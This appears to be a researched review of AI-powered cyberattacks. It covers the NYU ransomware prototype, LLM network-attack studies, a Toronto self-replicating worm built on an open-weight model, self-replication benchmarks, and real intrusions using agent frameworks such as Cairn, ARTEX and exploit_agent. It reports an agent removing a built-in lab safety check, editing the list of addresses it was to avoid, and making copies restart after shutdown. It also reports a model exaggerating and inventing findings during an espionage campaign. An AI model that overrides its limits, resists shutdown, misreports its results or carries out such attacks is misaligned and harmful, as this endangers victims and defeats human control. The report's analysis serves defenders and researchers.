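The malware ESET had found was the New York University prototype. The team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, Infosecurity Magazine reported in an update, and ESET didn't know where it came from. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET found out after two days. ESET's own correction is dated 3 September, a week after the press release. It said the NYU team had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled ESET's samples, but ESET stood by its description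 of the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET correctly identified the model, worked out what the program did and noticed that the function for destroying data seemed unfinished. It is much harder to infer the author's purpose from a file. The seven samples ESET listed, some for Windows and some for Linux, could have come from a criminal group developing a product or a doctoral student running tests. People also upload files to VirusTotal after being attacked, or to check whether antivirus products will catch their own malware.

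Evidence of an attack therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the emails that carried LAMEHUG to Ukrainian officials. A count of attacks should exclude PromptLock. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, likewise classifies the case as a hazard because it harmed no one.

### Attacks across a network

Ransomware 3.0 stayed on one machine. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could break into a network, move through it and extract data. Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and one member at Anthropic. They built ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. One replicated the network breached at the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and another drew on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier.

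In the first version of the study, from January 2025, models working from an ordinary command line almost always failed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the best result, taking one file out of 25 from one network. The researchers then added Incalmo, a software layer that turns a model's general decisions into working commands. With Incalmo, models fully succeeded in five of the ten networks and partly succeeded in four more.

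A revision in November 2025 expanded the test to 40 networks. Claude Sonnet 4 had five attempts at each network, of up to 75 minutes each. The goal was to obtain important data or take control of important machines.

| Result | Networks with Incalmo | Networks without it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| At least one target in all five attempts | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
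| At least half the targets, adding up all attempts | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Every target, adding up all attempts | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Singer and colleagues use the top row as their measure of success, saying that companies judge their own security testers the same way. The measure is generous, though a thief may need only one database. The bottom row is much lower partly because the model sometimes took one target and stopped, even when it could have asked Incalmo for other routes. Attacks that went well were fast and cheap. Incalmo emptied all 48 databases in the Equifax replica in 54 minutes, and the most expensive run cost about $15.

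The added software mattered more than model size. Smaller models with Incalmo captured every target in five of the original ten networks, while larger models without it did so in none. This supports Guan and colleagues' argument that a harness can supply much of what a weaker model lacks. It also means that the researchers supplied some of the skill. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out every step as well as plan the attack, it failed in all three networks where the researchers tested this. Anthropic acknowledges that the team built some of Incalmo's tools for these particular scenarios, and that threatening real networks would require new ones.

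Within a year of the first version, a newer model could do some of the work without Incalmo. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only standard tools, completed the Equifax attack in two of five attempts. It recognised the flaw behind the original breach and wrote a working exploit from memory. Sonnet 3.5 had stopped before finding the target machines. Schneier (2026) wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* that models were improving at this "faster than I expected". The Equifax flaw has been public since 2017 and is very well documented, which must have helped. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested.

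### Defenders, people and self-copying

The networks that Singer and colleagues attacked had no defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues later used the same test platform with AI agents attacking and defending. Without a defender, their attacking agent captured every target in networks of 6 and 30 machines. Against the best defence, it captured none. In a more realistic company network, a defending agent slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model defending the same network spotted the intruder ten times sooner, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

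The attacker's zero success rate against defended networks probably overstates the protection a company could expect. The defending agents were free to close the weaknesses that the exercise depended on, and few companies would let an AI agent reconfigure their servers while people were working on them. Several members of the team also work for Alias Robotics, the company that developed the smaller defending model. Still, the drop from every target to none is a good reason to distrust success rates measured on undefended networks.

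The prototypes were also tested without employees who had to open an attachment or who could notice something odd and phone the IT department. Raz and colleagues expect personalised ransom notes to put more pressure on victims to pay, but they judged the notes themselves, without testing them on victims.

These prototypes also did not copy themselves. Raz and colleagues excluded any spread between machines. Incalmo moved through networks, but unlike the worm of Guan and colleagues, it relied on a model that stayed on a commercial service.

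## Can a worm run on its own language model and spread without an operator?

Guan and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Toronto, designed their worm to run a freely available model on the machines it captured, so that no AI company could cut it off. In June 2026 they reported that it had spread through isolated test networks for a week with nobody directing it. Such a worm can therefore spread without an operator, at least on undefended networks. It is less clear that it can also supply its own language model, because the captured machines did not run the model themselves in the main experiment.

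### The experiment

The team built a network of 33 virtual machines to simulate a company's network. It included Windows and Linux servers as well as small devices such as a printer and a camera. The team planted at least one exploitable flaw in every machine. Some were catalogued software flaws, including the one WannaCry used. Others were setup mistakes, such as a default password or a service that required no login. The network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or other active defences, and every machine could reach every other.

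In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm on one machine and left it alone for seven days. To spread to a target, the worm had to identify a flaw, exploit it to gain administrator rights, and then install and start a copy of itself, which searched for further targets. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The researchers did not train the model further.

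| Task | Machines per run, on average | Share of all 33 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the flaw | 31.3 | 95% | 82% of attempts |
| Gain administrator rights | 23.1 | 70% | 44% of attempts |
| Install a running copy | 20.4 | 62% | 88% of captured machines |

The average run produced about five generations of copies, and two runs reached a seventh. The worm needed hundreds of requests to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues point out that this slow pace gives defenders more time to react than they would have against a worm that replays a fixed attack, though they expect the advantage to shrink as hardware and models improve.

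The figures for takeovers and copies are well founded. The worm could rewrite its own code, so the researchers didn't rely on its logs alone and also checked every machine from outside for running copies and administrator access. The detection figure is less reliable. Another language model compared the worm's list of suspected flaws with the real flaw, and the worm seems to have received credit even when it ranked the real flaw below false ones.

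### Where the attacks failed

When the worm missed a flaw, it had usually identified one that wasn't there or become stuck on a harmless service. But most failures came later, when it tried to exploit the flaws it had found. In 66% of these failures, the worm had the right flaw and a suitable technique but produced malformed code. It made syntax errors, gave tools the wrong settings, or failed to connect the steps of a longer attack. In another 25%, it identified the kind of flaw the machine had but couldn't find where it was.

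Guan and colleagues conclude that imprecise execution limited the model more than poor strategy did. They expect this problem to ease as small models get better at writing code. That seems very likely, since AI companies are working hard to improve coding for reasons unrelated to worms.

The best evidence that the worm adapts to its targets is that it handled set-up mistakes about as well as catalogued flaws. Averaged over machines, it exploited 55% of the mistakes it had identified and 52% of the catalogued flaws. A conventional worm could carry the public attack code that often exists for a catalogued flaw, but nobody publishes ready-made code for one company's misconfigured server. The worm could break into some machines only by using a password it had found on another, and its copies shared the passwords they found.

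However, the researchers report no comparison with a conventional worm that carries public attack code, so it is hard to say how many of the 23 captures required a language model. They also supplied a login for at least two of the machines, so the worm did not have to get into those on its own.

The 88% success rate for copying depended heavily on software the researchers wrote, so it doesn't measure the model alone. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install its own software, so the researchers built tools that packaged the worm, installed what it needed and started the copy. The model handled unexpected problems, such as a missing permission. This is a reasonable way to build a worm, and a criminal could do the same.

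### Easy machines and hard machines

The worm exploited an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70% of the network. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, a small error that changes nothing important. They divided 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of machines whose flaw the worm had identified. The 61.8% they give for copying in the same sentence is a share of all 33 machines. Fortune (2026) repeated the 73.8% as a share of the network, while The Hacker News (2026) described it as a share of the machines that the worm actively targeted.

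The worm's success rates per attempt and per machine suggest that its attempts on the same machine were not independent. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, the worm would take over a machine within three attempts 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³). It captured only 70% of the machines, even though it had a week to keep trying.

Part of the explanation is that the 44% appears to count only attempts in which the worm had already identified the flaw. Guan and colleagues also list the attempts on each machine, which total 337 takeovers in 996 attempts, or 34%. At that rate, three independent attempts would succeed 71% of the time, which is close to what happened. But the worms averaged only about two attempts per machine and spread them very unevenly.

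| Machines | Attempts | Takeovers | Success per attempt | Success per machine in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hardest | 310 | 19 | 6% | 21% |
| Other 27 | 686 | 318 | 46% | 81% |
| All 33 | 996 | 337 | 34% | 69% |

(The last column leaves out ten runs in which a set-up error made one machine impossible to break into.)

The worm's failures clearly cluster on particular machines. It took over the easiest machine on the first attempt in all 15 runs, but succeeded only once in 54 attempts on the hardest. If every attempt on every machine had the same 34% chance of success, the probability of a result that bad would be less than one in a hundred million.

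The machine that the worm captured only once in 54 attempts had the flaw behind the Equifax breach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had exploited that flaw from memory, but the worm also had to gain administrator rights through a second weakness. Another machine had the flaw that WannaCry exploited with fixed code, and the worm captured that machine in only 8 of the 15 runs.

According to Guan and colleagues, different copies retry a difficult machine until one of them succeeds. This is true of machines of middling difficulty, where a new attempt has a fair chance, but the worm succeeded only twice in 103 attacks on the two hardest machines. Predicting how far such a worm would spread in a real network therefore requires knowing how many of the network's machines are hard, which can't be worked out from a success rate per attempt. Real networks also contain machines with no flaw the worm could use, whereas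 every machine in the test network had one. If the hard machines are hard for the same reason, though, a better model could quickly raise the worm's success rate against them.

### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Two of the flaws were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and one was in Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code. The worm gained administrator rights on these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Over the 15 runs, it took over the three machines 41 times out of a possible 45.

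The worm did better against flaws that its model had never seen than against the network as a whole, probably because it had instructions. For the kernel flaws, Guan and colleagues gave it a document containing publicly available exploit instructions, and one of the two flaws is known to be unusually reliable to exploit. The result shows that a small model can follow new instructions and adapt them to the machine it is attacking. This part of the experiment doesn't show that the worm could work out an attack from a warning alone, which is harder.

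The experiment also doesn't show that the worm could keep itself up to date. The test network was cut off from the internet, so the researchers must have supplied the documents. Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm could absorb new flaws within hours of their disclosure, before most organisations have installed the fix. Attackers can already move that fast. Guan and colleagues note that somebody exploited the Marimo flaw on real systems within ten hours of its disclosure. A worm that needs five days to cover half of a small network would extend attackers' reach and save them labour, but it wouldn't be the first to exploit a new flaw.

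### Where the model ran

To run all 15 networks at once on 30 graphics processors, the team put the processors in a shared pool outside the networks and had the worm send its requests there. Five machines in each network represented computers with a suitable processor, but capturing one gave the worm no extra computing power. Every request travelled back through the chain of copies to the machine where the worm had started. Switching off that machine would have cut off every copy from the model, so the main runs had a single point of failure. Guan and colleagues say the worm has "no single point of failure", which may be true of the design.

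They tested the missing step separately by fitting the five machines with real processors, giving the worm administrator access, and having it install both itself and its language model. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Installing only the worm, which could use a model running elsewhere, worked in 30 of 32.

The two results make the full claim plausible. In the main runs, the worm captured nearly four of the five machines on average. If it then had a 69% chance of setting up the model on each, it would almost always have at least one working copy. But it would probably have spread more slowly, because each processor could handle between three and six requests at a time, while the shared pool allowed each run about ten. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their timings may overstate the speed of a worm that starts with a single processor.

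A bigger uncertainty is how often a real worm would find the hardware it needs. In the test network, about one machine in seven had it. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped between 15 and 20 million data-centre processors over four years and that most have enough memory for the model. But many of these processors presumably sit together in the data centres of large technology companies, so the total is a poor guide to how many a worm could reach from an ordinary office. Attackers are interested in computers that run models, and one reported agent hijacks exposed model servers.

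### Changes nobody asked for

The researchers did not tell the worm to modify itself, but it sometimes did. They had built in a check to stop anyone from accidentally launching the worm outside the laboratory, and on some machines the check wrongly blocked new copies. Several times, the worm read the error message, found the check and removed it. It also edited a list of addresses that it was supposed to leave alone. In two runs, it set a copy to restart automatically if somebody shut it down.

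None of this let the worm escape, because the real barriers were in the software that ran the virtual machines, and the worm had no access to that software. Guan and colleagues sensibly conclude that nobody should rely on safeguards inside code that an agent can edit. The episodes are also slight evidence that malware authors can't rely on a built-in limit, such as a list of countries to avoid, if the language model can edit its own files.

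Another accident showed how hard such a worm might be to remove. In one run, the team mistakenly packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, which found them, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers shut down all the copies they could find but missed one that still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again. They excluded this run from their results because of the passwords. The run suggests that defenders would have to change stolen passwords as well as clean the machines, as they must after a break-in by people.

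### Tests of self-replication

Researchers were testing whether AI systems could copy themselves well before anyone built this worm. Most of them were concerned about a different danger, that an AI system would escape its developer's control. *RepliBench*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, splits the problem into parts and tests them with 86 tasks. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's parameters, installing the model on a new computer and keeping it running there. None of the five models first tested posed a credible threat, but they could do many of the parts.

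AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracked 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI warns that a model that fails the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine them.

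Other groups have tested more of the steps together. Pan and colleagues tested about thirty models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), and one with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts. It had direct access to the target, so it didn't have to break in. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also required copies to persist and to work in different computing environments. The benchmark grades each model on separate scales for copying itself and for persisting.

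In May 2026, a month before the Toronto worm, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research added the break-in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), they told agents to attack a server with one simple flaw, find a login there, and install a language model with the software to run it. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models installed a Qwen model instead, because their own parameters are secret. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part.

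| Model | Refused | Took control of the server | Left a working model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures don't necessarily show a leap in hacking ability. Claude Opus 4 already took control of the server every time, and almost all of Anthropic's improvement came in the ordinary systems administration that followed, which was moving a very large file, installing software and getting a model to run.

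This also helps interpret the results of the Toronto worm, which failed at the break-in on most attempts but rarely failed to copy itself. Palisade's targets were much easier to break into, but its agents had no purpose-built copying tools. The copying tools that Guan and colleagues wrote for the Toronto worm seem to have removed an obstacle that stopped most of Palisade's models.

Air and colleagues then had copies attack further servers. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B started from a machine in Canada, broke into a server and installed a copy of itself there, and the new copy did the same to the next server. The chain reached three servers, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy ran on the hardware of the captured server. One successful chain isn't enough to estimate how often this would work. If each of the three steps had a 33% chance of success, this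 model's success rate for the first step in the main test, about one chain in 28 would succeed.

Air and colleagues gave each agent the address of its target, and every target had a suitable graphics processor and a login stored where the agent could find it. They think finding such servers on the internet would probably be the main obstacle for a real attacker. Their agents thus supplied their own computing power but attacked easy targets chosen in advance, while the Toronto worm found its way through a varied network but ran on borrowed processors.

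All these tests measure whether a model can copy itself, and give little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts, but their absence hardly matters for malware, because the attacker can tell the model to spread. AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

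### Objections from outside

Most critics accept that the Toronto worm worked but doubt that it would work elsewhere. In Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called it a proof of concept in a "target-rich test environment" and said even basic monitoring could flag some of its scanning and its repeated attempts to break in. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, said AI systems can set off defences because they are clumsy and do strange things (The Star, *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI*, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

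Guan and colleagues concede much of this. They say their experiment didn't test whether the worm could find scarce targets or survive active monitoring, and they list several signs of its presence that defenders could look for. But they reply that the worm was conspicuous because they chose not to hide it, and that a future attacker could ask the model to help with concealment. That is possible, but concealment would be another task for a model that already failed about twice for every successful attack, and each failure creates some activity that defenders could notice. Nobody outside the team has yet reported trying the worm against a defended network, so both sides are guessing about how much this would matter.

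Some of the public claims went further than the experiment. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, told the New York Times that defending against the worm would take "a perfectly secure system". His own results suggest otherwise, since every machine in the test had a flaw and no protection, yet the worm took over only 70% of them in a week. The paper also recommends familiar defences, such as dividing a network into sections so that one captured machine can't reach all the others. Papernot's claim that no single software fix would stop the worm is better supported.

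The worm's language model needed a processor with 80 GB of memory, although Live Science wrote that models of this kind can run on normal computers. Common data-centre processors with that much memory sell for $25,000 to $40,000. David Lie, a Toronto professor whom the team thanks for feedback, said in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that the worm "can learn". Its copies do save notes and share passwords, but the language model itself stayed the same throughout. Lie's broader view, that the work should hurry defenders along, doesn't depend on whether the model learns.

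Palisade's experiment drew similar replies in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the system as "a worm with a planner attached". The largest Qwen model in the test takes up about 119 GB, far more than an ordinary worm, and several experts thought that a monitored company would notice a transfer of that size. Air and colleagues answer that companies working with AI move files like this all the time, and that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make. That is a fair reply for such companies, which are also the most likely to own the necessary processors, but the transfer should stand out at most other organisations.

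### What the Toronto team withheld

Guan and colleagues put their discussion of misuse before the introduction, because the methods that prove the threat is real could also help someone build such a worm. They did not name the model, and they left out much of the harness's design, most of the worm's tools and how they solved several engineering problems. They also chose not to make the worm better at hiding, since they didn't need this to show that it could spread.

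Before publishing, the team consulted the university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. Only the team can currently use the code, but the university is working out how to give vetted researchers access. The team also plans to release the test network so that others can try out defences.

The central claim is that a good harness makes a small model dangerous, so tests that use a simple harness may underestimate small models. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check how much of the worm's success came from the model and how much from the tools and technical knowledge that the researchers supplied. The redactions also can't remove all of the risk. Perhaps the most useful fact for an attacker is that a model of this size is good enough, and the team could not report its result without revealing it.

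Palisade, by contrast, published its prompts, set-up scripts and records of the runs. It had less reason to withhold them because its agents used general-purpose harnesses against deliberately simple targets. Guan and colleagues had to work out most of their own procedures as they went along. They would like the field to agree on common rules for redaction, access and independent review of how such experiments are contained.

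## Have attackers used AI agents to carry out whole intrusions?

Attackers have used AI agents to carry out whole intrusions, sometimes with very little direction. In August and September 2026, one small team gave AI agents a series of targets, often with only a sentence about what it wanted, and got into or took data from ten organisations. The agents ran from the attackers' own server, so they weren't limited, as worms are, by the need to find machines powerful enough to hold a language model. People still chose the targets, and the known cases differ a good deal in how much else the attackers left to the agent.

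| Case | What people did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code, reported August 2025 | Directed the operation throughout | Data stolen from at least 17 organisations |
| Espionage with Claude Code, reported November 2025 | Chose targets and approved the main steps | About 30 targets, a small number breached |
| DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, May 2026 | Set the first task | No break-ins by the agent |
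| Cairn, August and September 2026 | Chose targets and goals, and supplied passwords at least once | Access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Set up the system and apparently chose French sites | Stolen data on the server, victims not named |

### Anthropic's two cases

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude Code looked for ways in, collected passwords and moved through networks. It also helped choose which data to steal, set the ransom and word the threats. But a person directed the operation throughout, as Anthropic noted when comparing this case with the next one.

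The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed that November needed less human direction. The company attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state, which used Claude Code to target about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) repeats that figure. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scouting to attacking and to make the final decision about which data to take.

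The percentage measures the agent's share of the work, which can rise without the agent gaining any control. Suppose a person takes 20 actions in an intrusion and an agent takes 80. If the agent then runs another 100 routine scans, its share rises from 80% to 90%, even though the person still makes all the same decisions.

Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

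Outside researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that security firms usually release so that others can look for the same intruder. It also corrected its claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second, saying instead that it made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get a model to follow their instructions so reliably when everyone else had to put up with refusals and nonsense.

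Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who may have received more detail, but that doesn't help anyone else check the 80 to 90% figure. Tentler's doubt looks weaker now that other companies have found attackers' servers with the agents' records still on them. Some of those agents needed very little help.

### Frameworks that anyone can download

Both attackers that Anthropic described had turned a general-purpose coding agent into a hacking tool. By 2026, attackers could download ready-made hacking agents. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break in and report the weaknesses they find, had begun publishing agent frameworks that automate much of the job. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, explains how two of these frameworks, ARTEX and Cairn, work. The user enters a target and an objective. The agents then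 plan an attack, look for flaws and test possible ways in, sharing what they find and changing tactics when something fails. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, names both as tools that attackers use, along with PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI.

Cairn, the attackers' framework, is easy to confuse with CAIRN, Fetterman's unrelated Cisco Talos toolkit. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, also writes the framework's name in capitals, and Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, mistakenly links the framework to an article about Fetterman's toolkit.

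In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an early use of such frameworks. A group probably linked to China used HexStrike and another framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent cybersecurity platform in East Asia. HexStrike kept a running record of the targets' exposed systems and switched between scanning tools without human instruction. Strix looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. These steps are preparation for a break-in, and Google did not say that the agents broke in.

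A second case from the spring came closer to an intrusion run entirely by agents. Attackers took over a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a campaign to collect passwords in bulk, all in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes the whole operation to agents, including the first break-in. SecurityBrief Asia mentions agents only in connection with the password campaign. If SecurityBrief Asia's account is right, people may have carried out the first break-in, which is usually the hardest part of an intrusion to automate.

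### An agent that failed on its own

Unit 42 got an unusually close look at an attacker in Zhuhai, China, because of a mistake by the attacker's own agent. The attacker ran the Chinese model DeepSeek in Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, and sent it instructions through Telegram. While carrying out one instruction, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home folder, which exposed the attacker's keys, target lists and session records to the open internet.

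In one session, from 7 May 2026, the agent worked independently for a long stretch, and Unit 42 recovered no human input after the first task. The agent started with a recent flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers and picked one running a vulnerable version, but failed to break in because of how the owner had configured it. It then compared ten families of products, chose flaws in the automation tool n8n, and found more than 25,000 n8n servers in China. It sampled about 100 of these and examined roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but none met the conditions the attack needed. The agent next tried about fifty other servers, which didn't meet the conditions either, and the record ends there.

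The attacker did better by hand, using ordinary scripts to steal data from three organisations and execute commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a Python tool that also appeared in the Toronto worm's test network.

Unit 42 argues that the agent failed narrowly, because it would have gotten into servers with weaker settings. That is true, but attackers have to choose flaws that work under common settings, and the person behind this campaign did that better than the agent. Unit 42 also credits the agent with doing hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. This seems far too generous, because the agent checked the software versions of about 40 servers in that session, which a short script could have done nearly as fast. It was more impressive that the agent noticed its first plan had failed and found another without help.

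### Cairn

The agents in Unit 42's later study of Cairn succeeded much more often. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, ten of which lost data or had intruders in their systems. Seven targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China and that one operator or a small team ran all the operations.

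Cairn works in a loop. The model reviews what it has confirmed so far, then chooses and carries out one action, and the framework records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model judges that it has reached the goal, when nothing is left to try, or when the operator stops it. Some operations took 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours. All of them used models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek, and the models did not refuse any requests.

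At an American teachers' union, the attackers got past the checks on new accounts, and the framework's own log recorded access to more than a million member records. Claude often exaggerated in the espionage campaign, so such figures need checking against the victim's systems. At an organisation that sets industry standards, the attackers guessed dozens of working passwords and overwrote a document in a live ballot. The overwritten document is hard to dismiss as an exaggeration.

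The agents had some help. One task, targeting a semiconductor equipment supplier, included the addresses of the company's remote-access servers and several shared passwords, which somebody must have collected beforehand. The operators also seem to have compared models, using a stronger DeepSeek model on targets that a cheaper one had failed to breach.

Choosing targets can be partly automatic as well. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports an internet search for Cairn control panels that their operators had left open, which found more than 20 that were probably malicious. Fourteen seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking group with over 1,100 attack projects, aimed mostly at organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. The group wanted lasting access to online shops and payment systems. In a typical task, software had apparently already selected shops by country and number of visitors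 and confirmed that they accepted orders. A person presumably set those criteria but did not have to pick each shop.

The panels also let a human operator add hints while the agents work, so a project that ran for two days may have had human help. Most of the 1,100 projects may have failed. One that succeeded ended with a webshell on the site of a major American online retailer. A webshell is a small program that lets an attacker run commands on a web server from outside. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three groups have misused the framework.

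### ARTEX

ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026 and attracted attackers within weeks. Its developer removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version were already in circulation. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) reports that the developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. Similarly, the security company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI after attackers misused it, but independent copies remain online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

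The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) gives the clearest examples of harm. Attackers using ARTEX stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, they compromised a cloud backup service from the software company ConnectWise, which gave them access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts.

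These attacks stand out for their speed. Some went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and Lazzaroni describes one that got deep into a network in fifteen minutes. In one burst, ARTEX left 27 log entries in 23 seconds while testing what a stolen account was allowed to do in Amazon's cloud. Sabin reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

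According to the FBI, ordinary security software blocked several attempts by ARTEX to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage all the accounts in a Windows network. The FBI first wrote that ARTEX needs minimal human interaction once somebody has set the objective. In a notice of 5 December, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI added that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. Both statements can be true, since supervising an agent may take no more than an occasional look at a screen.

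### Stealing the models too

Agents that work for days use a lot of computing power, and some attackers have begun to steal it. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) reports on an agent that searches the internet for exposed language-model servers to hijack and recruits other agents for a cryptomining operation. For years, criminals have hijacked servers for cryptomining, which turns computing power into cryptocurrency.

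The choice of victim is more interesting than the motive, because a captured model server gives an attacker both a powerful processor and a model that could run further agents. The Toronto worm's makers supplied both during its main runs. An agent that kept finding such servers and ran its own reasoning on them would depend much less on that kind of supply. A cryptominer doesn't need to do this, because the processors earn money either way.

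Other attackers steal access to commercial models instead. Sabin reports that Amazon found criminals using ARTEX to steal customers' credentials for AI services, then using those services to run more attacks. Lazzaroni reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has seen victims of such thefts billed more than $100,000 in a day and as much as a million dollars in total.

### exploit_agent

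On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main evidence was a staging server (a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data) that the operator had left exposed. The server held a framework called exploit_agent, which was connected to several commercial language models and to others running locally.

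exploit_agent is built around software updates. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after their vendors publish a patch, and works out from the difference which flaw the patch repairs. It then writes an attack on that flaw and runs it, presumably against sites that have not yet installed the update. The Toronto researchers had skipped the first part of this process by giving their worm instructions for the newest flaws. Skilled attackers have long studied patches in the same way, but it takes expertise and time.

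The evidence for Google's phrase "without a human in the loop" is largely how the system was set up. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) explains that exploit_agent could launch an attack without asking for approval or waiting for further instructions. Markovic quotes a comment in one of its configuration files that described the language model keys as being for "auto-exploitation" and called the project a pilot. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system was "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in". Someone still had to install it, buy or steal access to the models, and choose its targets.

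The system is attributed to a Russian-speaking operator because the comments were in Russian. Google named no group or government. The language of the comments is weak evidence, since programmers reuse each other's code and can write comments in any language, but no published evidence suggests a different origin.

Records on the server suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Lazzaroni notes that Google did not name the organisations or confirm that all of them had been compromised. The server held data stolen from victims, so some intrusions had succeeded. It also held more conventional tools, including scripts for guessing passwords, installing webshells and removing rival attackers' webshells. Neither Lazzaroni nor Otto reports how much of the stolen data came from automated exploits and how much from these scripts.

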